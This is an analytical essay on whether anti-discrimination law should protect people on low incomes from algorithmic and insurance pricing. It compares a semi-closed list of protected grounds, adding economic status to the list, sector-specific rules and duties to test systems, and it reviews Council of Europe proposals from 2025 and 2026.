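Estimates of the extra cost vary widely, even for home insurance alone. The Consumer Federation of America's *Penalized* (2025) estimates that a low credit score costs the typical American homeowner an extra $1,996 a year, which adds 99% to the premium. Blonz and colleagues found a gap of about $550 between the lowest and highest of their five credit-score groups in 2024, or 24% of the average premium. The Federation's estimate is based on research into insurers' quotes, while Blonz and colleagues looked at the policies people bought. People with low scores may avoid the insurers that penalise them most, so the smaller figure is probably closer to what they pay. That is still a lot for these homeowners, whose home insurance cost the equivalent of 24% of their mortgage payments in 2024, compared with 15% for the average homeowner.

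Blonz and colleagues also found that greater exposure to storms and wildfires does not explain why people with low scores pay more. Over 2015 to 2024, the gap was $336 a year before they accounted for disaster risk and $354 afterwards. Poor maintenance did not explain much of it either, since the gap was still $305 among homes less than 15 years old. Insurers did not add a larger surcharge for low scorers in states with high legal costs, which counts against the idea that insurers expect more fraudulent claims from low scorers.

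Homeowners do seem to differ in how often they claim. In ZIP codes with low average scores, they file more claims, though smaller ones, and their insurers pay out more relative to the amount insured. The likely reason is a lack of savings. If a burst pipe causes $1,500 of damage, a well-off owner may pay for the repair herself to keep her record clean, while her poorer neighbour has to claim. So at least part of the surcharge reflects a real cost to the insurer, but that cost arises because the customer is short of money. The researchers had claims data only by ZIP code, so they cannot say how much of the $550 this explains.

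A justification defence would probably protect that part of the surcharge, even under a law that names economic status. The extra that insurers charge customers for paying in instalments would be harder to defend. Australian insurers charge up to 11% more for paying monthly, according to the committee that oversees the industry's code of practice (Libatique, 2026, *Insurers charge up to 11% more for paying monthly, GICGC finds*). The insurers told customers that the cost "may" differ, but not by how much.

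An 11% surcharge for paying monthly is in effect an expensive loan, with an interest rate of about 26% a year. On a A$1,000 policy, the customer pays twelve instalments of A$92.50, the first at the start, so she borrows A$907.50 and repays it over eleven months. If the insurer's own borrowing costs 5% a year, financing accounts for about A$23 of the extra A$110. Administration and failed payments account for some of the rest. Default risk accounts for little, because an insurer that can cancel the cover when a customer stops paying loses far less than a lender would.

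Instalment charges fall on people who cannot pay a year's premium at once. *Fair by Design exposes insurance's 'women poverty premium'* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that in Britain, the campaign group Fair By Design argued in November 2026 that women on average pay a "poverty premium" through monthly payments and uncompetitive household policies. If that is right, women could already challenge the instalment charges as indirect sex discrimination, and insurers would have to show what offering monthly payments costs them.

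## If lawmakers wanted to extend protection, how could they do it?

Lawmakers could let courts recognise new protected characteristics, add economic status to the existing lists, write separate rules for each sector, or make companies test their systems for harm to poor people. Most ideas for wider protection would only make companies justify their decisions, whereas the bans on pricing by sex and by credit score forbid using a factor at all.

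The burglary premium and an online store's price for headphones show how much these routes differ. The store charges most customers €100 but charges people with a certain web browser €110, because its software predicts that they will not compare prices. In this example, these people are no poorer than other customers, and their browser reveals nothing about their ethnicity, sex or age.

### A list that courts can add to

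Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius want national legislators to put a general ban on discrimination in a constitution or statute, which people could invoke directly against both public authorities and companies. The ban would have a semi-closed list of grounds, like Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 21 of the EU Charter, but it would not share those articles' limited reach against companies. Existing laws would stay in place, with the ban as a safety net.

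Legislators would also have to decide when a company may differentiate on a protected ground. They could limit exemptions to a closed list, as the law does for direct discrimination by ethnicity, or accept any sufficient justification, as it does for indirect discrimination. EU law on age discrimination at work falls between the two. The directive lets employers justify an age limit under a general test and gives examples of acceptable rules, such as a maximum age for recruitment.

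In theory, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius prefer to combine a semi-closed list of grounds with semi-closed exemptions of this kind. But for AI they choose open exemptions, because they think nobody could write useful examples that cover online prices, hiring, medical diagnosis and predictive policing all at once. A company could then rely on the usual justification for any criterion.

They give four reasons for the semi-closed list:

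1. The named grounds have symbolic value and serve as a benchmark. If a company's criterion resembles them, for instance because it reflects prejudice, the company needs a weightier reason.
2. A claimant does not have to connect her case to a named ground, so she can challenge a decision based on her car or postal code directly.
3. She can complain that a prediction is wrong about her, even if it is right about her group.
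4. Courts can add grounds over time. They might come to treat low income as suspect and demand very weighty reasons for using it.

### Equal treatment and non-discrimination

The complaint about wrong predictions rests on a distinction between two principles. Under non-discrimination, differentiating by certain suspect grounds is wrong unless the real reason is objective. A clinic may offer breast cancer prevention only to women, for example. The principle of equal treatment requires a reason whenever someone treats similar cases differently or different cases alike, whatever the ground. Under this principle, the owner of one type of car could ask a court why she pays slightly more tax than the owner of another. Alice, who has never missed an electricity bill, could object that the company treats her like people who have.

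The semi-closed list is meant to combine the two principles, but the four reasons do not fit together well. If judges apply the benchmark strictly, they will reject the headphones buyer's claim, because a browser is nothing like ethnicity or sex. The Strasbourg court reads "other status" in roughly this way. If judges hear her case anyway, the list is open in practice, and the named grounds only affect how strict the judges are. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius seem to want the more open reading, since they expect people to be able to challenge the use of a car brand. Legislators who agree should write that reading into the law, because otherwise courts may well follow Strasbourg.

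The open reading brings back the drawbacks that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius see in fully open systems. Companies cannot know in advance which factors they may use, and might have to justify every one. Courts have to hear trivial cases, and the outcome may depend on the judges' own biases. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius concede that even their hybrid system does not provide a high level of legal certainty and that some people may find it too flexible.

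The present law is not very predictable for AI either, which weakens the objection about certainty. Gerards and Xenidis point out that direct discrimination is hard to trace inside an opaque model, so courts may treat most algorithmic cases as indirect discrimination, which already has an open-ended justification test.

A closed list of exemptions can also fail to provide certainty. Dutch blood banks used to exclude sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV. This looked like direct discrimination by sexual orientation, for which the Dutch statute had no public health exemption. But the Equal Treatment Commission decided that the rule was about sexual behaviour, which made it indirect discrimination that the blood banks could justify. That decision was hard to predict from the text of the statute.

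Legislators could limit trivial cases by requiring a significant disadvantage, as the European Convention on Human Rights already does for complaints to the Strasbourg court. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius also see some value in minor cases, which may help courts discover patterns that are more serious than expected. The risk of judicial bias is harder to address, particularly in cases about poverty, since few judges are poor.

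Under the general ban, the insurer would have to justify the burglary premium much as it would in France, so a surcharge that matched the extra claims would probably stand. That could change if courts came to treat low income as suspect, because accurate figures might then not be a weighty enough reason. On the open reading, a court would consider the headphones buyer's claim, but she would probably lose. The store's wish to earn more is a legitimate aim, and a court would be unlikely to find €10 disproportionate. In his 2020 article, Zuiderveen Borgesius himself writes that paying 10% extra for a T-shirt may not be a big problem.

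### Adding economic status to a closed list

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius advise against merely adding new grounds to closed statutes, because this would not solve the problems specific to AI. They are right about the headphones buyer, who would still have no claim. Their objection matters less for the burglary premium. If poverty were a listed ground, a customer could use published income statistics to show that the districts with high premiums are poor, and the insurer would have to justify its prices. She would also not have to wait for a court to recognise poverty as a ground.

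The new ground would need open exemptions. If legislators copied the closed exemptions for ethnicity, a lender could not ask about income at all.

Lawmakers would also have to choose whether to protect everyone or only poor people. Suppose a public swimming pool charges €6, but €3 to people on the minimum income. Under a rule that protects everyone, such as a ban on discrimination by "economic status", a lawyer who pays €6 could complain that the pool treats her worse because of her income. Means-tested benefits do the same on a larger scale, since the state refuses them to anyone above an income limit. With open exemptions, the pool and the state would normally win, but they would have to defend details such as why the discount ends at an income of €1,200 a month and not €1,300. A pool might drop the discount to avoid such legal arguments.

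Under a one-way rule, which protects only poor people, the lawyer would have no claim, but courts would have to decide who is poor enough to be protected, as in France. A cleaner who earns €1,250 a month and pays the full €6 could still challenge the discount if she counts as poor, arguing that the pool favours people who are only slightly poorer than she is.

Both versions therefore need an exemption for measures that help people on lower incomes, similar to the one in the Racial Equality Directive for ethnic disadvantage. With that exemption, the two-way rule seems the better choice for AI. If a model sets a higher price for someone because she earns €2,000 a month rather than €3,000, she could challenge this without first proving that she is poor.

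The exemption should not depend on motive. A seller might charge poorer buyers less only to earn more, as in the earlier example with prices of 39 and 100. That seller could hardly claim to be compensating anyone for a disadvantage, but the poorer buyers still benefit. Legislators could allow lower prices for people on lower incomes, whatever the seller's reason.

### Rules for each sector

Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that one set of rules for all algorithmic decisions would not be useful, because a chess computer and a credit score carry such different risks. No legislature regulated the industrial revolution with a single statute, he notes. Different laws dealt with work safety, consumer protection and the environment. For each sector, he would ask:

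1. Which rules apply, and what are they for?
2. What risks does algorithmic decision-making bring in this sector?
3. Given the purpose of the rules, does the law need to improve?

He offers this as a starting point for discussion and does not work it out for particular sectors. An important purpose of home insurance is to share risk, and if insurers classify customers too finely, cover may become unaffordable for some of them. This suggests limiting the price gap between areas rather than banning it. Take the two areas from the earlier example, with 1,000 homes each and expected claims of €300 and €100 per home. If no area's premium may be more than twice another's, the premiums become about €267 and €133. High-risk households save €33, compared with €100 under a single price, but low-risk households also pay only €33 extra instead of €100, so they have less reason to cancel.

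In online shopping, freedom of contract is the main principle, and a wrong prediction about a customer usually does her little harm. Legislators might be content with the notice of individual pricing that EU law already requires, or ban individual prices only for essentials, as Maryland did for groceries. Either option would still allow the shop to charge €110 for the headphones.

One weakness of the sector approach is that it can miss harm that adds up across sectors. Zuiderveen Borgesius's own article observes that decisions with small effects can have major effects together. A household in a poor district might pay €30 a year more for burglary cover, €60 more for car insurance and €50 more on a loan. The insurance regulator might accept the first two amounts as fair prices for risk, and the banking regulator might accept the third. Neither would be responsible for the €140 total, although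 he worries most about a group paying more for almost everything.

His sector approach is compatible with the general ban that he proposed with Gerards two years later. The ban would apply equally to an AI system and to a clerk who sets prices with pencil and paper, and in the later article they still oppose a general equal treatment law specifically for AI. Sector rules could supply the certainty that a general ban lacks, and the ban would apply to cases that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the sector rules.

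The two approaches could still clash if, for example, an insurer kept its prices within the two-to-one limit but faced a claim under the general ban. Legislators could avoid this by stating that complying with a limit on a factor justifies a company's use of that factor. EU consumer credit law already combines the two approaches by applying the Charter's semi-closed list to lenders.

### Making companies test for effects on poor people

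A company may not know that its model disadvantages poor people, and its customers are even less likely to know. In *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*, a study funded by Germany's anti-discrimination agency, Orwat suggests requiring organisations that use such systems to assess the risk of discrimination and document how the systems affect people. Equality bodies would have a legal right to see the documents if they suspected discrimination. He also discusses more detailed rules on which criteria companies may use, with bans for some high-risk decisions. He is mostly concerned with characteristics that the law already protects, so lawmakers would have to add income to what companies must test.

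The test could be simple for a home insurer, which does not know its customers' incomes but could sort postal codes by average income. Suppose that in the poorest fifth the average premium is €240 and expected claims are €120 per home, while elsewhere the figures are €150 and €100. Customers elsewhere pay 1.5 times their expected claims, and at that rate customers in the poorest fifth would pay €180. Higher claims therefore explain €30 of the €90 gap, and the insurer would have to find another reason for the remaining €60. Averages hide differences within a postal code, but they are good enough for testing a price that itself depends on postal code.

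A duty to test gives a customer or regulator the facts they need under some other law, but it does not by itself oblige the insurer to lower the premium. The online store would pass a test that compares income groups, because people with that browser are no poorer than others, so the test would not help the headphones buyer.

Orwat stresses that outside researchers can often prove discrimination by collecting publicly available results, without opening the software, as ProPublica did with the Princeton Review's prices. This does not work where nobody outside the company can see the results, as with most loan refusals. Publishing the code may not help much either. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites researchers who warn that understanding even a moderately complex program may require seeing it run with real users and data. A right to test the system would therefore help an equality body more than a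 copy of its code.

### Legislators, judges and enforcement

| Route | Burglary premium | Headphones at €110 | Who decides what is protected? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ban with a semi-closed list | Insurer must justify it | A hearing only if courts accept browser type as a ground; store probably wins | Legislators name examples, judges add others | Customers and equality bodies, through the courts |
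| Economic status on a closed list | Insurer must justify it if the expensive districts are poorer | No claim | Legislators | Customers and equality bodies, through the courts |
| Sector rules | Depends on the rule, such as a limit on the gap between districts | Lawful unless a rule covers such goods | Legislators and regulators | The sector's regulator |
| Duty to test by income group | Insurer must measure the gap but need not close it | No effect | Legislators | A regulator or equality body with access to the system |

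Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius regard the choice of grounds as political. When a parliament names a ground such as sexual orientation, it expresses a shared view that people should not suffer because of it. A court judgment has less symbolic value and democratic legitimacy. Parliaments can also create legal certainty faster, at least in theory, because courts depend on the cases people bring. But courts often recognise a ground first, and legislators follow.

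There is a strong case for leaving the decision about poverty to legislators. The choice affects prices, benefits and taxes, and a parliament can write the exemption for means-tested support at the same time, while a court has to wait until somebody challenges a discount. But poor people have little political influence, so parliaments may never act. Legislators who adopt a semi-closed list should name economic status among the examples because, as Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn, judges may otherwise infer that an unnamed ground deserves less protection.

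For algorithmic groups, judges or regulators have to decide case by case. If the general ban is in an ordinary statute rather than the constitution, parliament can still correct a judgment it finds unworkable.

Hardly anyone will go to court over €30 or €10. If the store overcharges 100,000 customers by €10 each, it earns €1 million, but no single customer's claim is worth a lawyer's fee. The two routes that depend on lawsuits therefore need collective actions or an equality body that can sue in its own name. Sector rules avoid this problem if the regulator has enough staff who understand the models.

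### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

None of the European proposals of 2025 and 2026 described here would add economic status to the equality laws. The most relevant is the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026), which representatives of its 46 member states adopted on 4 March 2026. It is not binding, and it mostly concerns testing and enforcement. Among other things, it recommends that governments:

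- introduce impact assessments that consider discrimination, before an organisation first uses an AI system and regularly afterwards;
- consider giving equality bodies the right to obtain information about AI systems and to test them;
- consider collective actions for victims;
- apply or consider rules that shift the burden of proof, notably where a claimant alleges that a company did nothing to prevent bias.

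It also calls for measures in particular sectors, including banking, insurance, housing and welfare, which is close to Zuiderveen Borgesius's approach.

The recommendation's semi-closed list of grounds includes property, social origin and migrant status but not income. The recommendation does not recommend that governments adopt such a list in their own laws for companies. It recognises discrimination by proxy only when a neutral-looking piece of information correlates with a protected characteristic. A postal code that stands in for low income would therefore count only if low income were a protected characteristic, and the browser would not count at all. The Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence* page says that the recommendation focuses on sex and gender, racism, and sexual orientation and gender identity.

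In late 2026 the equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called for stronger regulation because AI can make discrimination faster, less visible and harder to challenge. The committee had a similar focus, on gender bias and violence against women and girls.

There has been more practical progress on enforcement. In September 2026 the Council of Europe launched a tool for detecting algorithmic discrimination and finding redress, which it describes in *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports in *Avrupa'da ayrımcılığa katkıda bulunan yapay zeka sistemlerinin tespiti için rehber hazırlandı* that the tool is a guide for equality bodies, and that the project behind it worked for two years with such bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal.

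The project concerned AI in public administration, so the guide is better suited to a benefits agency's risk score than to an insurer's prices. Belgian law already lists wealth as a protected characteristic, so a Belgian equality body could use the guide to check whether such a score disadvantages poor people.
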